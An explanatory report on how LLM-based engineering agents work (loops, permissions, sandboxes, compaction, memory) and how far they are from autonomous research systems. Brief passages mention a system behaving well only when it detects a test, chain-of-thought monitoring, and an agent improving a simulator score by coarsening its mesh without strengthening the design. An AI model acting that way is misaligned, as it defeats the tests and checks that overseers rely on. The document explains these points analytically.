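# Engineering agents built on foundation models, and how future autonomous research systems would differ

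## What separates an engineering agent from an autonomous research system

An engineering agent is a program that uses a large language model to build, repair, test or optimise something, most often software. The model produces text. A second program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. OpenAI's researchers use such agents all day to help develop the company's next models, which raises the question of how far they are from a system that could run research and development by itself.

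### The parts of an engineering agent

A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad body of data and then adapted to many tasks. Engineering agents use large language models, which are foundation models that take some text and produce a likely continuation. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the" with a space at the end, which becomes a list of six numbers.

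A model's weights hold what it learned in training. They are numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine which token is likely to come next. In current engineering agents, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so every call starts from the same blank state. A model seems to remember an earlier remark because the software has sent it the conversation again. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at one call.

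The harness is the software that assembles and sends the text for each call to the model. It also gives the model a set of tools (functions that the harness runs on request), checks permissions and stores records. The model and harness together make up the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it, but "harness" can cover both.

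Suppose an online shop keeps promising deliveries on public holidays, and an employee asks an engineering agent to fix this. The harness sends the model the request, along with standing instructions, a list of tools and a summary of the shop's code. The model replies with a request to search the code for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and calls the model again with the result. After dozens of calls, the agent has found the faulty function, rewritten it, run the shop's tests and corrected a failure. The employee reviews the change and puts it live. The next morning, a similar fault turns up on the returns page. The model's weights haven't changed, so the agent can use what it worked out the day before only if the harness saved it in a file.

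### What research and development consists of

Repairing a function is a small part of what a development team does. For AI research there is a fairly detailed account of the rest, from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from the database in which American economists look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 jobs, and it lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company in six categories. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' work by the same scheme, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, describes the six phases roughly as follows:

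- **Decide**: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
- **Design**: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build**: code and datasets.
- **Run**: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users.
- **Analyse**: experiments, models, deployments, other people's work.
- **Communicate**: findings, feedback, status, decisions.

With different examples, the list would also fit an aircraft maker. But it describes how people work, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in very different ways that the list would not cover.

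Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that eight researchers, interviewed in 2024, described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. It concludes that hypotheses come fast, implementation is slow, and the work needs both. An agent could therefore take over most of a researcher's hours without changing who chooses the hypotheses. Counts of hours saved or lines of code written are weak evidence of who is directing the research.

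At OpenAI in September, people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Of the six phases, this covers all of Decide, the selection of ideas in Design and the verdict at the end of Analyse. OpenAI also found that its agents' output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. That small share is weaker evidence than it looks, because output is measured in tokens. Cancelling a project takes one line and programming one takes thousands, so Decide would look tiny even if agents made half of the decisions.

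Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from are more direct evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's researchers on safety monitoring and post-training (the later training stage, which shapes a model for use) credited people with every central idea they named. Credit was less clear in pre-training, the long first stage. Pre-training researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one reported that an idea of their own began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the recollections of a few employees. OpenAI sells Codex, so crediting people runs against its commercial interest, but the company also has reasons to appear in charge of its own research.

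Agents can be better at analysis than at building, so the phases are not steps that they master in order from building to analysis. OpenAI estimates that between August and October, agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success at analysis here means carrying out an analysis that somebody asked for, not deciding what to do about the result.

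### Five differences, all of them matters of degree

An autonomous research system is one that chooses research and development problems, runs projects lasting weeks or longer, and judges the results, all without human direction. OpenAI says it reached a more modest milestone in September 2026, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

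Many systems could fall between an engineering agent and an autonomous research system. Epoch AI rates each of its sixty-odd tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Because each task is rated separately, the same system can rate 4 for monitoring a training run and 1 for choosing what to train. A system's overall position depends on five things.

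One difference is who chooses the problem. An agent told to "make delivery dates skip public holidays" has almost nothing to choose. An agent told to "reduce complaints about delivery" has to work out what annoys the customers, which may not be the dates, and one told to "improve the business" has to choose nearly everything. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki looks forward to "a whole research lab in a data center" but wants people to set the goals. By June 2026, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were describing "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would therefore fall short of full autonomy by design.

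How long a system works without direction is different from how long its tasks are. Researchers usually measure a task by the time a skilled person would need, which may be far more or less than the time the agent runs. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of that rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae notes. The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Projects lasting weeks are far beyond this, and giving agents more time is not enough to achieve them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues, describes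 an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on an open research question. Both runs ended hours early, with more than half of the model-call budget unspent.

Another difference is where a system keeps its memory. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes two layers in a typical harness: a full transcript and a much smaller working memory that holds the current task, the important files and recent notes. Both are files on a disk, and the agent starts each session with nothing else from its earlier work. In continual learning, by contrast, a system's experience during use makes lasting changes to its weights or to some other learned memory. Between the two, a developer can train the next version of the model on records of agents at work, so that experience does reach the weights, but only months later and by the developer's choice.

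Present models reason largely by writing. Before it answers, a model generates text that talks through the problem, called the chain of thought, which Willison likens to a person thinking out loud. A harness can store this text, and people or other programs can read it. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are passed along as internal numbers and never become words. Even present models' reasoning is not fully readable, since each token comes out of a calculation that nobody reads directly, so the two approaches differ in how much computation happens between one readable token and the next.

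Last, someone or something has to judge the result. The shop's tests did much of this for the delivery dates. Such a check, which can be a test suite, a simulator or a score, is called an evaluator. Reid and colleagues regard software as something of an exception because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. A legal opinion needs a qualified lawyer to assess it, and a long-range plan may have no correct answer to check against. Open-ended research is more like the plan than the shop's software. In the experiment with the six-day limit, the researchers who had originally worked on the two questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Automatic reviews during the runs had already found many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and carried on as before. Two papers are very few, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and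 may have preferred their own approach. But the experiment suggests that to judge a result, a system must not only detect its faults but also change what it does in response.

The definition of an autonomous research system covers who chooses the problem, how long the system works without direction and who judges the results, but not where it stores its memory or does its reasoning. A system that keeps its memory in files, reasons in plain English and runs a laboratory could therefore meet the definition, though people disagree about whether anyone could build one.

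### What a risk assessment is

Before releasing a powerful model, developers try to determine whether it could cause serious harm. This assessment has four main parts. Suppose the concern is that criminals could use an agent to break into a hospital's computers. The assessors first set out a route to harm, meaning the steps by which someone with access to the agent could end up harming patients. They then test whether the agent has the abilities those steps require, perhaps by having it attack practice networks. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of ability set in advance, above which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Finally, they examine those safeguards: refusals, programs that monitor the agent's activity, and limits on who may use it.

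OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this pattern for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and "AI self-improvement". The self-improvement category covers the abilities that would make a system an autonomous researcher. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached the "High" threshold in this category.

A claim that a system is safe enough can rest on three kinds of argument:

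- **The system could not do the harm.** Testers tried hard to bring the ability out, with good tools and a generous budget, and did not find it.
- **Safeguards would stop it.** The system may have the ability, but monitoring, restricted permissions or human approval would catch the attempt in time.
- **It would not try.** The system has the ability and might get past the safeguards, but its training has left it with no tendency to act that way.

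In practice, assessors combine the three arguments. The claim of inability is the first to fail as models improve. Once an agent reliably breaks into the practice networks, nobody can argue that it lacks the skill, and assessors have to rely on the other two arguments. The claim that a system would not try is probably the hardest to support, because a system that behaves well only when it detects a test could produce the same good results.

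All three depend on how current agents work. Because the weights are fixed, the model being tested is the same one customers will use. A monitor that reads the chain of thought works only if the reasoning is written in words.

### Three views of what is missing

One view is that further training of the foundation model is enough, and that the same loop that repaired the delivery dates will then handle projects lasting weeks or months. A second view is that progress depends mainly on the system around the model, meaning its tools, its stored memory, its evaluators and the way it divides work among many agents. A third view is that neither is enough and autonomous research needs a different kind of model, such as one that keeps learning during use or does most of its reasoning internally.

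People combine these views. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher OpenAI plans for 2028 will be a multi-agent system, so it would rely on organisation as well as better models. But the views imply different answers to some fairly definite questions. Can notes in files stand in for learning in the weights when a project runs for months? Does training on work that a program can check also improve a model's judgement about work that no program can check? Must reasoning move out of text to get much further? How much does an agent's ability change when only the harness changes? On the last question, Raschka suspects that GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, would roughly match OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at coding if it had a harness like Codex, though he calls this speculative.

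## How an engineering agent works through a task

Suppose a small team has a script, `train.py`, that trains a model to identify plant species in photographs. A run takes 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and the trained model identifies the right species in about 91% of photographs not used in training. The team asks an engineering agent to make the script faster without losing accuracy. The task suits an agent well because a computer can measure both running time and accuracy.

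### The first call to the model

The harness starts by assembling the model's prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order that OpenAI's Codex uses. Codex puts general instructions and tool descriptions first, followed by notes on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request about `train.py`.

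The system prompt contains the agent's general instructions. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the complete prompt for Ark, a small agent meant for teaching and research. The prompt has 33 lines, while the loop that drives Ark has 18. It gives the model the role of a coding assistant and requires each reply to have a set form, consisting of a brief thought, one action and the input for that action. It allows five actions: listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests and finishing. Other lines address faults found during development. For example, Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had not read, so Valente added a rule that it must read a file before changing it. Commercial agents have much longer prompts. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the one in Codex at several hundred lines.

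The model's first reply would probably be a sentence of explanation and a tool call, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat train.py"}}
```

The `cat` command prints a file. If the agent has permission, the harness runs the command and adds the contents of the script to the history, with an identifier that links the result to the request. Then it sends the whole history to the model again.

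### The loop, and when it stops

The rest of the job repeats the same few operations:

```
history = system prompt + tool descriptions + request
repeat, up to a step limit:
    if history is close to the context window:
        history = compact(history)
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
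        run it, if permitted
        add the result, or the refusal, to history
```

After reading the script, the agent runs it briefly under a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. The agent finds that the graphics processor is idle for 60% of the run because the script decodes every photograph from disk again on each pass through the data. It edits the script to decode the photographs once and keep them in memory. The project's 14 tests pass, and a run now takes 22 minutes.

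Next the agent switches the arithmetic from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which modern graphics processors handle faster. A test fails because the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, has overflowed. The harness adds the error message to the history, and on the next call the model proposes keeping 32 bits for the loss alone. The tests pass and the time falls to 15 minutes. A third change, processing more photographs at once, cuts the time to 11 minutes, but accuracy drops to 89.7%, so the agent undoes it.

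The 15-minute version scores 90.8%, slightly below the old script's 91.2%. The difference may be chance, because training starts from random numbers and two runs of the same script rarely score the same. The agent trains each version three more times, which takes 2 hours and 45 minutes. The old script scores 91.3%, 90.8% and 91.1%, and the new one 90.9%, 91.2% and 91.0%. The averages are practically equal, so the agent reports that the new script is faster with no measurable loss of accuracy.

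Codex stops when the model sends a reply without a tool call. Ark stops when the model chooses the "finish" action or reaches a maximum number of steps. Neither rule depends on the state of `train.py`. An agent that had skipped the six extra runs would have stopped in the same way and could have sent the same message.

Some harnesses add a check at this point. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. If the model changes code and then tries to finish without running a new check, the harness sends it back to work. This would catch an untested edit, but not a comparison that rests on one lucky run.

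### What the source code of real agents contains

Most agents elaborate on this loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds five kinds of loop. Seven of the agents mainly use ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, as it did with `train.py`. In a generate-test-repair loop, the harness runs the tests itself after each edit and returns any errors to the model. In a plan-execute loop, the agent drafts a plan before carrying it out. A retry loop makes several complete attempts and picks one, and tree search explores branching sequences of actions. Eleven of the 13 agents combine two or more kinds of loop.

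Five of the agents show how much the designs vary:

| Agent | Tools the model can call | Main loop | When the history gets too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | The user directs each edit; the harness tests it and asks for repairs | A model summarises older messages |
| mini-swe-agent | 1 | ReAct | The agent crashes |
| AutoCodeRover | 8 | A search phase, then a patch phase | Limits on search rounds and results keep it short |
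| Codex CLI | 20 or more | ReAct | A model summarises the history |
| Moatless Tools | Up to 37 | Tree search | The harness keeps the most recent items that fit |

The number of tools doesn't reliably indicate what an agent can do. Aider's model has no tools because the user picks the files and the harness extracts the edits from the model's reply. mini-swe-agent has one tool, a command line, which is enough to read, search, edit and run code. Every agent whose model chooses its own steps can do those four things, whether it has one tool or dozens. Rombaut didn't measure performance, so the comparison can't show which design works best.

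Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven systems, including the commercial agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For Claude Code they relied on a copy of the source that had circulated in March 2026, so some of the details may be out of date. The systems range from mini-swe-agent, whose central code is about 100 lines long, to Codex, with about 1.1 million. Most of the additional code handles security, user interfaces, error recovery and connections to other programs rather than the task itself. None of the systems runs on a general-purpose agent library, although several exist. To find relevant code, they mostly search for exact text, as a programmer would, and none uses the numerical similarity search common in other language-model software.

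The two studies suggest that developers largely agree on the basic loop and abilities. Developers disagree much more about how an agent should handle a long history, for which Rombaut counts seven strategies in 13 agents.

### What the agent may touch

A command line that can run `train.py` can also delete the photographs, so a harness needs rules about which commands to run. In Codex, a policy file determines which commands the harness runs, which need approval and which it refuses. When a command needs approval, a second model can review it first. The operating system also confines commands to a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

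Other developers handle permissions very differently. Google's Gemini CLI has four modes, ranging from one in which the agent can only read and plan to one that approves everything automatically. Pi, a deliberately small agent, runs its tools with all of the user's permissions. Its developers argue in the documentation that users could mistake a partial sandbox for real protection. Hermes users can turn on automatic approval, but the agent still blocks twelve especially destructive kinds of command, such as wiping a disk.

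A limit enforced by the harness is much stronger than one written in the prompt, which works only if the model complies. It can be hard to tell from the prompt whether the harness also enforces a limit. In OpenCode, the description of the editing tool warns that an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. Prompt rules also change quickly. In April 2026, Mistral's agent had a firm rule against committing changes (saving them to the project's version history). By July, its prompt included instructions for doing so.

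An agent may need approval when nobody is there to give it. Suppose the agent working on `train.py` tries to install a faster image library overnight. If it is running in the background in Claude Code and needs permission, the harness automatically denies the request, and the agent has to find another way or stop. Automatic approval would let it continue, but without a person checking the request.

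### What a long history costs

Sending the whole history again at every step quickly becomes expensive. Suppose the starting prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000 tokens of replies and results. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the hundredth 208,000. With a starting prompt of *P* tokens, *a* tokens added per step and *n* steps, the total is

*nP* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

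which comes to 10.9 million tokens for 100 steps. For 200 steps it is 41.8 million, nearly four times as much, because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Tirmazi and colleagues quote a price of $10 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At that rate, the input for the 100-step run would cost $109, although the agent has gathered only 208,000 tokens of different text, which would cost about $2 to send once.

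Caching removes much of the waste. The provider keeps its calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them when the next call begins with the same text. In the 100-step run, about 98% of the input repeats earlier text. According to Bolin, when caching succeeds, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, not to its square.

An agent can reuse cached computation only for the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier prompt from the first token onwards, so after a small change near the top, the model has to process everything that follows again. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. If the user changes the permissions during a session, Codex now adds a message at the end instead of editing the original permissions text.

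Caching lowers the cost of processing a long history but doesn't shorten it. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the run would get stuck at step 96, where the input fills the window and leaves no room for the model's reply. An agent therefore can't keep its full history through a job of a few hundred steps. Models also tend to reason less well as their input grows, so the useful limit may come sooner.

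### Compaction and what it loses

Compaction replaces the history with something shorter. Codex has usually sent the model the whole conversation with an instruction to summarise it, then replaced the conversation with the summary. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model write a summary once the history passes a threshold. After summarising, Claude Code reloads up to five files. Gemini CLI keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word, and in the version that Rombaut examined, it then asks the model whether the summary left out anything important. Before summarising, OpenCode can delete the output of old tool calls, which is often long and no longer needed.

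For the `train.py` job, a summary might record that the agent had cut a run to 15 minutes by speeding up the loading and the arithmetic. If the summary left out the failed attempt to process more photographs at once, the agent might well try that again and spend another 11 minutes rediscovering that it lowers accuracy. If the summary also left out the words "without losing accuracy", the agent might keep the change despite the lower accuracy.

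A harness could write a new summary from the full record at every step instead of relying on an old one, but that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a session with 800,000 tokens of history, having Claude Fable 5 write a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Agents therefore keep the old summary and later summarise it together with whatever has happened since. Anything the first summary left out is also missing from the second, unless the agent comes across it again. Codex shows users a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

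A summary's length also sets a mathematical limit on what it can preserve. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a single message from Alice, who has seen the whole history, to Bob. Bob must then answer a question that Alice didn't know in advance, using only her message. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob keep his errors below that rate. Suppose the agent may have tried any combination of 1,000 settings. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible records of what it tried, so if the agent must always be able to tell from the summary whether it tried a given setting, the summary needs at least 1,000 bits, however good the model is.

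To see how close a real service comes to such limits, the researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a history containing 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a particular item was in the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording set membership, made far fewer errors in the same space. A control experiment showed that compaction had removed the information.

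The test was hard for a system that writes summaries in prose, and few coding sessions depend on a list of 15,000 items. But research constantly raises the same kind of question, such as "have I already tried this?" The practical remedy may be to keep such lists outside the summary, since the mathematical limit applies only when the agent has nothing but the summary to consult. Hermes stores its old conversations in a searchable database, so its agent can look up an earlier attempt if something prompts it to.

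Codex now condenses conversations using an OpenAI service that returns a partly encrypted result, which Bolin says "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Users can't read the encrypted part to check what it includes, as they could with an ordinary summary.

### Subagents and memory files

An agent can also keep its history short by giving part of the work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Suppose that after 20 steps, the agent working on `train.py` has to find out how an unfamiliar image library stores its data. Reading the library's code takes another 20 steps and adds 40,000 tokens. If the agent does the reading itself, the harness sends those 40,000 tokens again at every later step, which comes to 2.4 million tokens over 60 more steps. A subagent could do the same reading and return a 500-token answer, which would account for only 30,000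 tokens over those steps. The subagent's own calls would use about 580,000 tokens if it starts from the same 10,000-token prompt. Delegation carries much the same risk as compaction, because the main agent never receives the details that the subagent left out.

A subagent can start with a copy of the main agent's history instead of a blank one, which is called a forked context. The main agent then doesn't have to explain the job again, and because the copied text is identical, the provider may be able to reuse its cached calculations. But the copy takes up space in the subagent's context window from the start. Codex can copy either the full history or only the last few turns. OpenCode has ready-made subagents for different kinds of work, including an "explore" type whose editing tools are off by default. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied can run more than one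 agent.

A memory file can carry information from one session to the next. The simplest kind is a page of instructions that the user writes, often named something like AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt each time. The team could use it to require that accuracy always be measured from three runs. In other systems, the agent writes its own notes, for example that larger batches reduced accuracy on the plant photographs. An agent that opens the project a month later could then avoid repeating the experiment.

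Developers disagree about who should control these notes. In Codex, a background process extracts notes from past sessions, and then a separate agent merges them into files. Gemini CLI's agent can edit its memory files directly, but notes drawn from past sessions go into an inbox for the user to approve. Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, roughly a page of text in total. Five of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined keep no notes between sessions. Most of those five were designed for benchmarks, in which every task is supposed to be independent.

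The notes need to be accurate because later sessions rely on them. If the agent wrote "16-bit arithmetic breaks training" after the first failed test and didn't correct it, later sessions might avoid the change that saved seven minutes.

### How runs fail

Agents often take longer when they fail than when they succeed. Rombaut summarises several studies of agents' step-by-step records, most of them on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real faults reported in open-source software. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were between 12% and 82% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. Fan and colleagues found that a failed attempt could use up to four times the resources of a successful one. Bouzenia and Pradel saw failing agents repeat similar actions without adapting to the results. They also found that in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, the model's action didn't match its written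 reasoning, and that these mismatches were strongly associated with failure.

Hard tasks take longer and agents fail them more often, so the link between long runs and failure doesn't show that long runs cause failure. The studies also used different models for different agents, some of them now well behind the best available, so the percentages are a weak guide to current systems. Agents still repeat actions that aren't working often enough that developers write code to prevent it. Gemini CLI stops a run after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Pi has no such check and no limit on the number of steps.

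Agents also often struggle to find the right place to make a change. Ceka and colleagues, whose study Rombaut also describes, found that locating the fault was the main bottleneck for five agents on SWE-bench. An agent can write a good repair for the wrong function. The right place was fairly easy to find in the `train.py` job, because profiling led directly to the photographs. Without that measurement, an agent might have started with the arithmetic, which took less than half of the running time.

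Ceka and colleagues also found that agents that wrote tests early succeeded more often. But when Chen and colleagues changed the instructions so that agents wrote more or fewer tests, success rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. One explanation is that agents write tests early when they already understand the fault, so the tests are more a sign of a good run than a cause of one. Another is that an agent's tests share its misunderstandings, so if it has misread what a function should do, its test will check for the wrong behaviour.

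### When a simulator replaces the test suite

Engineers also write much of their work on chips and machine parts as text, so an agent can use the same loop there. A chip designer describes a circuit in a hardware description language, which looks like program code. A simulator calculates how the circuit would respond to given inputs, and other programs estimate its size, speed and power consumption. For a metal bracket, an agent could edit a script that defines the dimensions, then run a program that estimates the stress throughout the bracket under load.

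The evaluator is very different, however. A software test often takes seconds and either passes or fails. A detailed simulation can take hours, and it returns numbers that somebody has to interpret. Over 100 consecutive steps, 30-second tests take 50 minutes in total, while three-hour simulations take twelve and a half days. Trying something and reading the error message is a sensible way to fix `train.py` but a poor way to design a bracket, where the agent needs to choose its experiments more carefully or run several at once.

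The harness also has to handle slow feedback. Codex's shell tool lets the model set a time limit for each command, which suits programs that finish fairly soon. For a simulation that runs overnight, the harness would have to start the job, let the agent work on something else and return the result later. By then the provider may have discarded the conversation's cached calculations, and compaction may have removed the record of why the agent ran the simulation.

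Simulators can also miss weaknesses in a design. To estimate the stress in a bracket, the program divides it into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Larger pieces make the calculation faster but can hide a dangerous stress at a sharp corner. If the agent can choose the size of the pieces, it can improve the bracket's score without making the bracket stronger. The team can guard against this by locking the simulator's settings and checking the final design with smaller pieces, though this check takes longer.

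Even a careful simulation won't include every flaw in the metal or every way people will use the part. To learn what it missed, someone has to make the bracket and load it until it breaks. The result may arrive weeks after the agent has finished, and it will help the next design only if somebody stores it where the harness can retrieve it.

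## The view that better models in the same loop are enough

When an agent repeats a failed command, leaves an experiment out of its summary or stops before checking its result, the loop has worked properly but the model has made a poor choice. A better model would make fewer poor choices in the same loop. Some developers therefore expect autonomous research systems to be today's engineering agents with stronger models, running for weeks instead of hours and in many more copies.

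### What the developers plan, and why

According to The Information, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki put dates on this expectation in an autumn 2025 livestream, predicting systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI judged its systems to be closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher.

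In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Pachocki described Codex as a very early version of the AI researcher and expected models soon to be "capable of working indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). He was more cautious about the models he had. The Decoder reports from the same period that they finished in a weekend experiments that once took him a week to code, but that he wouldn't let them design a complex system. By September he was writing that the core challenge of automating AI research "is not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

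The fullest argument for this view is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. It concedes that the company's Claude models are still much worse than people at choosing goals, but argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are already good at that. Choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so research would speed up a great deal if people spent most of their time on it and agents did the rest, even if the agents never learned to choose well.

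Suppose people spend 5% of a laboratory's working time choosing research directions, and agents do the other 95% of the work ten times as fast. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.95/10 = 0.145 of the original time, so the laboratory runs about seven times as fast. However fast the agents became, it could run at most 20 times as fast. It would still not be an autonomous research system, because people would choose all the research directions.

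To reach that conclusion, Anthropic needs the bolder claim that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Jack Clark, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the essay, goes further in his own *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), where he describes his "reluctant view" that AI research will be automated from end to end. The joint essay is more tentative and leaves open the possibility that good judgement might not come from more computing power and data, and that getting past this obstacle might take a new architecture.

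### How training could replace parts of the harness

Reid and colleagues attribute much of the progress in agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts tasks that a program can score, and the developer adjusts the model's weights according to the scores.

Speeding up `train.py` could become a training task. Eight copies of the model attempt it, each in its own loop with the usual tools. An evaluator runs each finished script several times and awards 1 point if the script is faster and equally accurate, and 0 otherwise. If three attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves 0.625 for a success and −0.375 for a failure. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion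 to these numbers.

Training doesn't require anyone to explain why an attempt failed. If agents that trust one lucky run fail the evaluator's check more often than agents that repeat the measurement, training over thousands of tasks makes the model more likely to repeat measurements. A rule like the one in Hermes, which sends an agent back to work if it hasn't tested its code, would rarely take effect.

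Planning, summarising and delegating can improve in the same way, as long as the training tasks require them. In a run long enough to need compaction, an agent whose summary omits a failed experiment is more likely to waste time repeating it, and so to fail. *OpenAI’s plan for an automated AI researcher*, a secondhand account of Pachocki's case, mentions training on harder tasks that require models to manage large contexts and split work into subtasks. Once a model has learned such habits, the harness needs little beyond the loop, a few tools and the permission rules.

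Training on long tasks is difficult because they provide little information for the time they take. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, one attempt at a task that takes a person an hour lasts 12 minutes, while one attempt at a month's work lasts about 33 hours. The evaluator may return a single score in either case, even though the longer attempt involves thousands of actions. If training compares eight attempts at a task and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. With a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time.

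Developers can reward intermediate results, but for projects lasting months they will probably rely on models carrying over habits learned in shorter tasks. According to the same secondhand account, Pachocki cites the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as evidence that models also work coherently for longer as they improve in general.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence that models are becoming able to complete longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

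METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then tests a model, usually with six runs per task, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

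When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) revised the series in January, using 228 tasks. The first five rows of the table below come from that revision, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
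| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 hour 46) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 (1 hour 57 to 8 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 (2 hours 50 to 12 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

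The intervals widen because the suite had too few difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in the January revision, although the model hadn't changed. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

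In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and doesn't take the model's 12-hour horizon literally. But Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks she considered that forecast much too conservative.

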